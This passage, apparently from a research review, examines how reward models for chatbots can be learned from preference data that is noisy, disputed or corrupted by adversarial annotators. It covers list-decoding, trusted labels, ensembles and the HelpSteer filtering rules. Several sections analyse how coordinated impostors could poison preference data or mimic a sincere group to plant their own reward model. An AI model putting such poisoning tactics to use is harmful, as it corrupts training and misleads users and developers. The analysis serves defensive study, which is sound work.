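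The main obstacle is that preference datasets have too few labels. The notes in Goyal and colleagues' dataset have an average of about 123 ratings each, while MultiPref has four per comparison and many preference datasets have one. A reward model would therefore have to compute intercepts and factors from the text, as LoRe does with its basis scores. Estimates for individual people would also be rough. When Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated quality sensitivity from each, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.50 for those with 50 to 100. The median contributor to Community Alignment, with 67 comparisons, would be in the second group.

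A single dimension is also more plausible for American politics than for chatbot answers. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US congressional votes. People who compare chatbot answers may disagree about length, tone, caution and politics, and their views on one may not predict their views on another.

Finally, X can leave a post without a note when the camps disagree, but a chatbot usually has to answer. On a disputed comparison, the shared score would be close to zero, so a chatbot trained on that score alone would choose mostly based on its earlier training. In the Pell Grant example, the 60 well-off students could no longer outvote the 25 poorer ones to get the paragraph removed. The poorer students could not get it added either, although the model would have recorded that they wanted it.

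## Fitting several preference models instead of one

No single estimate is reliable once half of the data may be corrupted. A developer who keeps several reward models can fit a separate one to each group of sincere annotators, and a good model can be among them even when most of the data are corrupted, though one of the models may instead fit the annotators who corrupted the data.

### Short lists of candidates

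In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that at least one of them is accurate. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied this for data in which a fraction α of the points, possibly well below one half, come from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. In the earlier case of 50 annotators at +2 and 50 at −2, a list of both values contains the right one whichever half is good.

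The list can be kept short by requiring each candidate to be supported by its own αn of the n data points, which allows at most 1/α candidates. Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm comes close to this limit for losses that curve upwards enough everywhere, such as squared error. For any slack s up to one half, the list has at most 1/((1 − s)α) entries, and the error of the best entry grows as s shrinks. With α = 25%, the minority's share of the hundred annotators, and s = 10%, the list has at most four entries.

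The bad data can't spoil every entry, because it has to be far from the good data to do much harm, and that makes it easy to separate. Suppose that 25 sincere people have margins near −2 and 25 impostors want to move their average. Impostors who report −3 are hard to distinguish from the sincere people, but they move the average by only 0.5. To move it by 5, they would have to report −12, and the algorithm could then identify them as a separate cluster.

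With many dimensions, bad data points can each be at an ordinary distance from the centre while all deviating in the same direction, which makes the variance in that direction unusually large. The algorithm gives every data point its own parameters and requires all these parameters to lie inside a small ellipse, so bad points can affect good ones only by changing the ellipse's shape. The algorithm treats points that change the shape too much as outliers and removes them.

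If the good points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the list has on the order of 1/α entries, and one of them is within a constant times

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the true mean. We can apply this to the hundred annotators by treating each person's column of +1s and −1s as a point. If everyone has margins of 2 in one direction or the other, σ is 0.65, and for α = 25% the expression comes to 1.87. On 24 comparisons, half of them disputed, the average majority column and the average minority column are 5.3 apart. The guarantee therefore distinguishes the two views if the unstated constant is below about 1.4.

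The guarantee also requires at least d/α points in d dimensions, so a hundred annotators are enough for only 25 comparisons. Preference datasets have far more comparisons than annotators. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators, but it would need about 42,000 annotators who each labelled every comparison. Fitting a reward model directly, without the table, doesn't help. Charikar and colleagues analyse a linear classifier trained, like a reward model, with the logistic loss, and find that their bound is essentially uninformative. It allows an excess loss of order 1/√α, while a model that scores all outputs equally has a total loss of only 0.69.

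### How many entries bad annotators can fill

A group of bad annotators can also imitate a sincere group well enough to earn an entry. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, calculate how long a list has to be if it must include every sincere group. With k sincere groups, the smallest of which is a share w of the data, and a contamination fraction ε, the list needs at least

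$$k + \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

entries, because the outliers can split up into ε/w copies of the smallest group, each with different views. Fifteen bad annotators cannot make a full copy of a minority of 25, so in the running example two entries can be enough. If the minority had only five members and the majority had 80, the fifteen could pose as three more groups of five, and the list would need five entries. Nothing in the data would show which of the four small groups was sincere.

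The developer has to choose the smallest group size worth recognising. With earlier list methods, a low threshold made the estimates less accurate for everyone, because these methods treated each group as if it were as small as the threshold and counted members of other sincere groups as outliers. Dmitriev and colleagues first split the data into clusters and then estimate each group's size. For well-separated groups with normally distributed data, and ignoring constants, this reduces the error from 1.73 for every group to 0.41 for the majority of 80 and 1.18 for the minority of five. Including small groups then mainly makes the list longer.

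### Trusted labels that choose from the list

A developer can use a few trusted labels to pick the right entry. Charikar and colleagues call this setting semi-verified learning, where the developer has untrusted data and a small number of points known to come from the distribution of interest. They expect the number of trusted points needed to choose among m candidates to grow only as log m. In the 100-annotator example, the majority's and minority's models differ on half of the comparisons. Seven trusted labels on random comparisons therefore have a more than 99% chance of including at least one comparison on which the models differ, and one is enough to choose between them if the trusted labels contain no slips.

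A trusted label on a comparison where the sincere groups agree rules out the reversers' model but fits both sincere models. Choosing between those two requires labels on disputed comparisons, where each label reflects the taste of the person who gave it. A developer who has staff members write the trusted labels will therefore end up with the model closest to the staff's own preferences.

An early result of this kind comes from Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. In their setting, n workers rate n items, a fraction α of the workers are reliable, and the others may coordinate against them. A manager checks a few items personally. The aim is to select nearly all the high-quality items, with at most a share q of low-quality ones among those selected. If a fraction β of the items are high-quality, then apart from constants and logarithms this takes

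$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3 q^4}\ \text{ ratings per worker and }\ \frac{1}{\beta\,q^2}\ \text{ ratings by the manager.}$$

Neither the number of items the manager rates nor the number each worker rates grows with n, and the manager's number doesn't depend on α. With α = 25%, β = 50% and q = 10%, the manager rates about 200 items, but each worker rates about 1.3 million. The formula is therefore useful for seeing how the effort scales, but not for planning a labelling project.

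Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the reliable fraction can be if each person answers only r questions. Good evaluators err independently with probability p on each yes-or-no question. Given a few trusted answers, nearly all the true answers are recoverable if

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

If each evaluator gives ten answers and the good ones make no errors, only one evaluator in 1,024 needs to be good. If good evaluators err 12% of the time, the minimum rises to about one in 285.

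With three questions, for example, there are eight possible patterns of answers, so each pattern comes from one eighth of the people on average. If a quarter of the people always answer correctly, the correct pattern is above average whatever the others do, and the algorithm can rule out every pattern at or below one eighth. For the hundred annotators and three disputed comparisons, about 61 people choose A every time, about 31 choose B every time, and each of the other six patterns has about one person, so only the majority's and the minority's patterns remain. Doing this for every set of three comparisons leaves a limited number of possible answer sheets, and the algorithm uses trusted answers to choose among them. Below the limit, recovery is impossible because the bad evaluators can choose their answers so that all patterns are equally common.

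Meister and Valiant present the method as a way to learn one demographic group's preferences from data that doesn't record demographics. For example, a company could hire a few students to rate some products, then use their ratings to extract the preferences of students in general from its old customer data. Similarly, trusted labels from minority annotators could recover a minority view that a filter would have removed. Low-rank methods are unlikely to work as well for very small groups. If each person has only r entries in the table, some rank-r matrix always fits the data exactly, and such a matrix can represent at most about r groups.

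The algorithm needs an extreme amount of data because many people must have answered every possible set of r questions, and 1,000 comparisons form 166 million sets of three. For the fast version, the number of trusted answers needed grows as 4^r. A slower procedure needs far fewer, on the order of 100 for r = 3 and 90% accuracy. All members of the target group must also share the same true answers. If members disagree, their differences would count as errors, and those errors would not be independent.

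Some methods use trusted labels to remove annotators. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) covers the case where most workers may be adversarial and the rest, a fraction α, answer correctly except with a small probability η. A wrong answer can then get at most a share 1 − (1 − η)α of the votes, so the algorithm can accept any larger majority without checking. It sends a question with a smaller majority to a trusted expert and keeps only the workers who agreed with the expert. This needs only a constant number of expert answers, however large the dataset.

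Suppose the developer allows for 75% adversaries among the hundred annotators, so that α is 25%, and takes η to be close to zero. The algorithm accepts the 90–10 votes on shared comparisons and sends the 65–35 votes to the expert. If the expert prefers A on one of these, the algorithm removes 35 people: the whole minority, the five reversers and about half of the coin-flippers. If the expert shared the minority's taste, it would remove the other 65. Zeng and Shen assume that every question has one correct answer, so close votes in their setting are useful for finding liars, but in preference data close votes also occur where sincere people differ.

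### One answer per group

A developer who already knows which groups may disagree can use *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025), which extends MACE by giving each group its own correct label on each item. An annotator's competence is the probability that they give their own group's label rather than spam, and the model estimates the labels and competences together. If nobody from a group has labelled an item, NUTMEG can estimate that group's label from other items where the remaining groups gave the same answers as they did on this one.

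In a synthetic test, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, labeling 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average spamming rate from 0 to 25%. They kept five randomly chosen labels per item. As disagreement increased, MACE and four other methods that infer one label per item got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most answers for both groups. NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's answers fell by 4.22% on average as the spamming rate rose to 25%. Its estimates of annotator competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

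NUTMEG was less reliable near the extremes, overestimating disagreement between the groups when it was rare and underestimating it when it was nearly constant. Small groups also require more labels per item. With five random labels per item, a third of the items have no label from a 20% minority. A further test included 10% spam and groups that disagreed on a fifth of the items. Five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group with 30% of the annotators, compared with the 80% that would come from always giving the minority the majority's label. A group with 10% of the annotators needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, which costs less than collecting more labels from everybody.

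The simulation followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, so the results on real ratings are more informative. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset in which people of known gender, age, race and education rated the politeness and offensiveness of texts. They trained classifiers with a separate output for each group and compared the predictions with labels from annotators not used in training. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave more accurate predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or all the raw labels. For offensiveness, accuracy did not differ significantly. They conclude that opinions about offensiveness probably did not vary systematically between these demographic groups.

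Ivey and colleagues excluded groups with 5% or less of the annotations from this experiment, so it doesn't show how NUTMEG treats very small minorities. The comparison also used the held-out annotators' raw labels, including those from careless annotators, so a method could score better by predicting carelessness as well as taste.

NUTMEG would solve most of the problem of the hundred annotators if it were given the right groups. It would infer separate labels for the 60 and the 25, and assign full competence to both groups and almost none to the coin-flippers. But demographic groups seldom match groups of people who share the same taste. Suppose the 85 sincere annotators are 45 older and 40 younger people, and that 18 of the older and seven of the younger hold the minority view. Most people in both age groups prefer A on disputed comparisons, so NUTMEG would infer A for both and treat all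 25 dissenters as spammers, as MACE would. Ivey and colleagues recognise that disagreement within groups is common, but left it out of the model to focus on differences between groups.

The NUTMEG paper suggests that a developer without demographic data could group annotators by their past behaviour, but it does not test this. Such grouping could bring the 25 dissenters together, but it could also put a coordinated set of bad annotators in a separate group. If annotators declare their own group, a few impostors may be enough to distort its labels. A 20% minority has one label per item on average, so two people who falsely claim to belong to it and agree with each other could often outvote its real members.

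### Ensembles that match the vote shares

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups and annotator identities. They train several reward models, each with a weight, and want the weighted share of models that prefer A to equal the share of annotators who prefer A on every comparison. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the two shares is at most ε. (In this subsection and the next, ε is this error and not the contamination fraction.)

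A small ensemble is enough. Choose k annotators at random and give each one's true reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share in the sample is right on average and has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

At least one possible sample does as well as the average, so an ensemble of about 1/(4ε) models is ε-calibrated, however many annotators there are. For a typical error of ten percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 models suffice. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but not how to build it, because nobody observes the true reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even given exact vote shares on a single prompt. In practice, they add one model at a time and train each to predict what the previous ones get wrong.

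Halpern and colleagues tried this with up to eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets that included MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were enough to match the votes better than any single model that always picks a side, and the gains tapered off at about six. This is a weak baseline, because a model that always picks a side can only predict 0% or 100%, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can match a 65–35 vote with a margin of 0.62. The argument for the ensemble is that each member ranks outputs from one consistent point of view. The members did rank new responses quite differently from each other, but the experiment could not show whether they correspond to views that real people hold.

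Vote shares alone cannot settle that question. Both of these ensembles match the hundred annotators' votes (90–10 and 65–35) perfectly:

| Preferred output on shared / disputed comparisons | Weight in ensemble 1 | Weight in ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A / A (majority view) | 65% | 55% |
| A / B (minority view) | 25% | 35% |
| B / B (reverses the majority) | 10% | 0% |
| B / A | 0% | 10% |

Ensemble 1 happens to give the minority its correct number, and ensemble 2 gives it ten too many. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same vote shares, and aim for any calibrated ensemble, not the true one. Both ensembles also reproduce the bad labels, because a perfectly calibrated ensemble matches the vote shares in its data, including any contamination. Each gives a tenth of its weight to a model that prefers the worse output whenever all sincere people agree,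 although only five annotators chose the worse output on purpose.

### Whom the outlier theorem leaves out

Halpern and colleagues do offer a way to exclude extreme members. They define a reward function's disagreement score as the probability that it contradicts a randomly chosen annotator on a random comparison. It is an outlier if this score exceeds β times the lowest possible score, plus an allowance of (β + 1)√ε. They prove that for any β of at least 2, outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that removing them leaves an ensemble with a calibration error of at most

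$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta-1}\right)^2.$$

At β = 11, for example, a perfectly calibrated ensemble can lose its outliers and still have an error of at most 0.01.

The score measures distance from the whole population, so both unpopular preferences and bad-faith annotations raise it. The scores for the running example are below.

| Reward function | Score against all 100 annotators | Score against the 85 sincere annotators |
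|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 22.5% | 14.7% |
| Minority view | 37.5% | 35.3% |
| Reverses the majority | 77.5% | 85.3% |
| Outlier cut-off at β = 2, perfect calibration | 45% | 29.4% |

Among all hundred annotators, only the reversed view is an outlier. If the developer first removes the fifteen bad annotators, the lowest possible score drops, the cut-off drops with it, and the minority becomes an outlier. In a population of two sincere groups with perfect calibration, this happens to any minority with a share below 1/(β + 1), which is one third at β = 2 and 8% at β = 11. How often the minority disagrees makes no difference, because rarer disagreement lowers both groups' scores in proportion. (The allowance makes the definition more lenient for imperfect ensembles. With ε = 0.01 and β = 2 it adds 30 percentage points, and the minority of 25 would stay.)

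The procedure in the proof ranks the members by their distance from the ensemble's average prediction and removes the most distant ones, up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1), whether or not they meet the definition of an outlier. It works very well on ensemble 1 at β = 11, where it removes the reversed view and leaves the majority and the minority with 72% and 28%, close to the true 71% and 29% among sincere annotators. But if everyone is honest and 10% hold a minority view, the procedure removes that minority at the same β. Under the theorem, both removals count as equally small changes, since each shifts the predicted vote shares by at most ten percentage points.

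### Who selects from the list

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use an ensemble. A chatbot can show answers from all the models, combine them into one answer, use the model that best fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random in proportion to the weights. Letting users choose resolves the conflict in the Pell Grant example, because the poorer students get the paragraph and the well-off students don't. Random choice would give each student the wrong answer some of the time and, like random dictatorship, would make some answers depend on bad entries. Users who chose for themselves would probably never select those entries.

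With a single reward model, organised adversaries had to change the majority's answer, which took 15 of the hundred annotators on a disputed comparison and 40 on one where most annotators agreed. When the developer fits several preference models, adversaries can get one of their own with only as many people as the smallest group the developer is willing to recognise, perhaps five. But that model has little effect unless users or the developer choose it.

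A better strategy for an adversary is to imitate a group that people will choose. Charikar and colleagues point out that an adversary can create a fake cluster very close to a real one, so that the algorithm has to merge the two or risk splitting the real one. Suppose that 25 impostors copy the minority's answers on everything except questions about one company's products, which make up 1% of the comparisons. If the algorithm merges the groups, the minority's model is split evenly between the two sets of answers about those products. If it keeps them separate, the list has two versions of the minority's view. Trusted labels from real minority members could identify the right one, but it would take about 300 labels on random comparisons for a 95% chance of including even one question about those products.

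Before any user chooses a model, the developer sets the minimum group size, decides whose labels to trust, and defines the groups or the outlier threshold. Each of these decisions can exclude sincere people, and the developer can't tell from the labels which settings are fair. A sincere preference also doesn't necessarily deserve its own model. If five annotators sincerely want a chatbot that helps them defraud others, the developer would have to refuse to offer their model even if it passed a perfect test of sincerity.

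## What filtering removes from real preference datasets

Fitting several preference models helps only if the data still contain differing preferences. Public preference data had either one annotator per comparison or several annotators' labels merged into one until Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published individual labels for two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. Many dataset builders also remove labels, comparisons or whole annotators because of disagreement.

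### The HelpSteer rules

To build NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 American annotators rate chatbot responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, also removed the ratings of people it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. A final filter dropped every prompt on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples. Together, these stages removed about half of all annotations.

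Wang and colleagues filtered their data because their early experiments suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, as noisy ratings can make it harder for a model to learn what deserves a high score. They acknowledge that annotators may also disagree because their preferences differ, and they describe the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

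The same team applied a similar rule to direct comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team averaged the three closest labels, but dropped the pair if these three spanned more than 2 points. For example, if the labels were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the team would drop the pair. This rule removed 10% of the pairs. The team also excluded from training a further 22% of the rest, whose average rounded to zero, as when two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other. Together the two steps removed about 30% of the pairs.

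Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the rule again in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. They reason that if even the three closest labels are far apart, either the task was too subjective or some annotators missed something important. The filter does not distinguish between these two very different problems.

### Agreement that the filter creates

The HelpSteer papers measure agreement between annotators with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the final filter. In HelpSteer2-Preference it rose from 0.489 to 0.843 and then to 0.878, and in HelpSteer3-Preference it reached 0.890.

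Some of the first increase may reflect better work, since the HelpSteer2 team also clarified its guidelines during the project. The increase in HelpSteer2-Preference came entirely from deleting labels and pairs. Selecting for agreement raises agreement whether or not it removes errors. Suppose five people choose between A and B by flipping coins. At least three must give the same answer, so keeping the three closest labels makes the vote on every pair unanimous and raises kappa to 1.

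The HelpSteer scale has a similar effect because it runs from −3 to 3 with no zero. Among any five labels, at least three favor the same response, and those three can't differ by more than 2 points. The disagreement filter therefore never drops a pair with five valid labels. If two annotators find the first response much better and three find the second much better, the filter deletes the two as outliers, and the pair enters the training data as a unanimous preference of maximum strength.

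Suppose that all hundred annotators report a strength of 2 and that the developer randomly chooses which of them label each comparison. The rule then keeps a comparison only if at least three of its labels agree.

| Labels per comparison | Shared comparisons kept | Wrong answers among these | Disputed comparisons kept | Answer A among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% | 32% | 86% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.4% | 69% | 82% |
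| 5 | 100% | 0.9% | 100% | 76% |

The filter is very good at removing errors on shared comparisons, where 10% of the labels are wrong without it. On disputed comparisons, 71% of sincere annotators prefer A, and filtering inflates that share, slightly with five labels and considerably with three. With three labels, the filter also discards two thirds of the disputed comparisons, so the reward model learns little about the questions that divide people.

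The filtered datasets produce good reward models by the usual tests. The RewardBench benchmark tests whether a reward model scores a designated better response above a worse one. Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% on it after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also contained responses from stronger chatbots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. And because every RewardBench item has a single correct answer, a model can't lose points for ignoring minority preferences.

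### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues used the unfiltered labels for about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them then tested the list by classifying 50 more pairs from each dataset, and agreed moderately well (kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

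| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the chatbot is capable of | 4% | 4% |
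| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, in one prompt a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response gives 356 words of advice, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both are reasonable, but if a filter deleted the outvoted annotators' labels, the reward model would learn that one length is right.

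Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from annotators' errors. The table supports a weaker claim, that most diverging pairs differ in some way annotators could disagree about. The classification relied on the texts, so a careless click on a pair with a long and a short answer would still count as a dispute about length. None of the ten causes is carelessness, and even the "errors" row covers mistakes by the chatbot, which some annotators may have overlooked or considered minor. The study also didn't classify pairs on which annotators agreed, and many of those probably contain a long and a short answer too.

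The 39% figure doesn't show how many pairs are truly disputed either, because with four labels per pair, a few errors produce many divided votes. In the running example, 10% of labels on the shared comparisons are wrong, and 34% of those comparisons would have a divided vote. If no pair were disputed and just under 12% of labels were wrong, 39% of pairs would be divided. (This ignores ties and slight preferences.) The divided votes probably come from both disagreement and error, in unknown proportions.

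### Reward models and judges that miss the dispute

A developer might hope to skip the filtering and let the reward model register which pairs are disputed. In theory, the fitted margin follows the vote. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training some on majority labels and others on every individual label. They then calculated the average probability that each Bradley–Terry model gave to the response it preferred:

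| Held-out MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% |
| Annotators had strong, opposed preferences | 82% | 69% |

Training on all labels made the model less confident everywhere, but hardly less confident on disputed pairs than on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, its confidence was 68% on disputed pairs and 72% on agreed pairs. A disputed pair had a smaller margin than an agreed pair only 44% to 49% of the time, so using small margins to detect disagreement was slightly worse than a coin flip. The result about fitted margins assumes that the model can adjust each pair's margin separately, whereas these models had to predict the votes on new texts.

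Their alternative gives each response a mean score and a variance, like the distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues, but also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It raised the detection rate to 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted which response people preferred as accurately as an ordinarily trained model. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts how annotators' ratings spread over the five-point scale reached 65%. A developer with only one label per pair still couldn't rely on such a model to identify disputed pairs.

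AI judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a standard judge declared a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

### Labels flagged as noise

Many datasets have only one label per item, so builders can't measure disagreement directly and may turn to software that looks for suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran one such open-source tool, Cleanlab, on five datasets. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other labels, and flags the label if the two conflict strongly enough. It flagged 38.97% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 47.77% in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and between 1% and 6% in the other three.

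The two high figures can't be ordinary error rates. If 48% of labels were reversed at random, even a unanimous preference would appear as a 52 to 48 split, and the data would be almost worthless. The figures also depend on the tool, since the Hölder-DPO estimate of contamination in Anthropic's data was about 25%.

A label can conflict with a prediction without being wrong. HH-RLHF mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, so two similar refusals can receive opposite labels without anyone making a mistake. The dataset's 321,600 labels are also twice the number of comparisons in its training set, which suggests that the tool judged each response separately. If so, a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabelled. This might explain why the two datasets of comparisons have so many flags and the three with ratings have so few.

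Even with a perfect prediction model, flagging couldn't separate mistakes from unpopular preferences, because the model receives only the text. If 35% of people would choose B on some kind of comparison, the best possible prediction is 65% for A, whether the 35% are sincere or careless. Any threshold that flags careless labels for B would therefore flag sincere ones too.

Pan and colleagues built a training method, SelectiveRM, on the same principle. It matches labelled texts to the reward model's predictions at the lowest total cost, where the cost of matching one text x, with label r, to the prediction r̂′ for another text x′ is

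$$\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2 + \ell(r,\hat r').$$

Here z(x) is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. A match gets a high penalty if the texts differ in meaning or if the label contradicts the prediction. The method may leave unmatched a share of the labels equal to Cleanlab's estimate of the noise, and those labels don't affect training. On HH-RLHF this would mean ignoring about 39% of the data.

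The method's proof assumes that each text has one true score and that similar texts have similar scores. Sincere groups with opposed preferences violate the first assumption, and the labels that are hardest to match will often be the smaller group's. Pan and colleagues note the related limitation that the method could fail if the noise is as systematic as the real preferences.

For their main experiments, they used the three datasets with few flags because they considered those labels reliable enough to serve as the truth. They then reversed 20% of the training labels. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, the best result among 16 methods. Like other tests with reversed labels, this one doesn't show how the method treats minority preferences.

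### Removing annotators who disagree

None of these datasets records which annotators were careless. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets in search of this information, but only two had both several labels per item and answers from known spammers, which here means any careless or low-effort annotators. Most dataset builders had deleted or lost the spammers' answers.

The first dataset is DICES-350, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Nineteen of them were spammers. The second is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Forty of them were spammers. The original teams had identified the spammers with manual checks, attention tests and data such as working times.

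Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator in three ways and removed those with the lowest scores, a few more at a time:

- The first score is a person's competence according to MACE.
- CrowdTruth multiplies a person's agreement with the combined label by their agreement with other individuals, and counts disagreement less on ambiguous items.
- The third score is a person's average Cohen's kappa with every other annotator.

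They measured accuracy as the share of annotators whom each method classified correctly as spammers or genuine. Removing nobody already gives 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the MTurk survey, because most people are genuine. If a method removes k of N annotators and s of those are spammers, its accuracy changes by

$$\frac{2s-k}{N}.$$

A method therefore beats doing nothing only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the MTurk survey, no method met this condition at any cut-off. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa met it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, with the best results at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as it removed more annotators.

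The researchers also compared the average label on each item after filtering with the average among genuine annotators only. Every method moved the averages further from the genuine ones once it had removed more than about 5% of annotators. CrowdTruth did this fastest on DICES-350 and reduced the variety of answers most. Five percent is about six people on DICES-350, which has 19 spammers, and about ten on the MTurk survey, which has 40. To stay within that limit, even a filter that made no mistakes would have to leave most of the spammers in the data.

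### Spammers who aren't random

The methods did badly partly because they test for the wrong behaviour. Most spammers gave answers as varied as those of genuine annotators and could not be distinguished by their labels. The few who stood out, most clearly on DICES-350, were unusually consistent, giving the same answer again and again.

Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the problem using artificial spammers. All three methods were good at finding spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and kappa never did better than removing nobody, because such spammers agree with others fairly often. MACE found all of these spammers on DICES-350 but failed on the MTurk survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers looked competent.

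The ten coin-flippers in the running example are therefore an easy case, as are the random annotators in many simulations. How a fixed spammer would look in comparisons of chatbot answers is less clear. If the two responses appear in random order, someone who always clicks the left one looks like a coin-flipper. But someone who always picks the longer response without reading it could often agree with the majority, and would look much like a person who sincerely prefers detail.

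Neither dataset contains pairwise preferences, so the 5% limit may not apply to reward-model data. The original teams may also have misclassified some people as spammers. The finding that labels alone reveal only a few bad annotators seems most likely to carry over. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as time spent on each task and test questions with unambiguous answers.

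### Acceptable answers that come second

Merging labels into one winner can also discard answers that nobody objects to. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers on topics such as religion, language and work. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three raters, who could accept any number of the answers. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

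On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more raters. A procedure that keeps only the most popular answer would drop at least one of them. Answers in the third position won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

The 79% is about what chance would produce. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. By the stricter count, 21% of prompts had several answers that all three raters accepted, only slightly above the 18% or so expected from random acceptance. The raters' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about speaking Malay in a private company, for example, all three accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and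 business habits.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but an ordinary one would give the second answer a somewhat lower score, not erase it. The harm comes later if training pushes the chatbot strongly towards the highest score, or earlier if the comparison format can't record that both answers are fine. HelpSteer2-Preference left out the tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, so they must choose one answer even when both are equally acceptable. If their slight preferences cancel out, the team excludes the pair from training.

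### Where filtering is justified

Some disagreements do have a right answer. About a third of HelpSteer3-Preference consists of programming and science tasks, for which Wang and colleagues required relevant work experience or a degree. If two of three programmers notice that a piece of code doesn't run, the third label is an error and the reward model is better off without it. (If only one of the three notices, the same rule removes the correct label.)

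Factual quality also matters a great deal in ordinary chatbot data. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness ratings but only 0.06 with verbosity ratings. These figures were calculated after filtering, and the filtering may have inflated the first, but they are compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found. Annotators can agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one and still disagree about length when both answers are correct.

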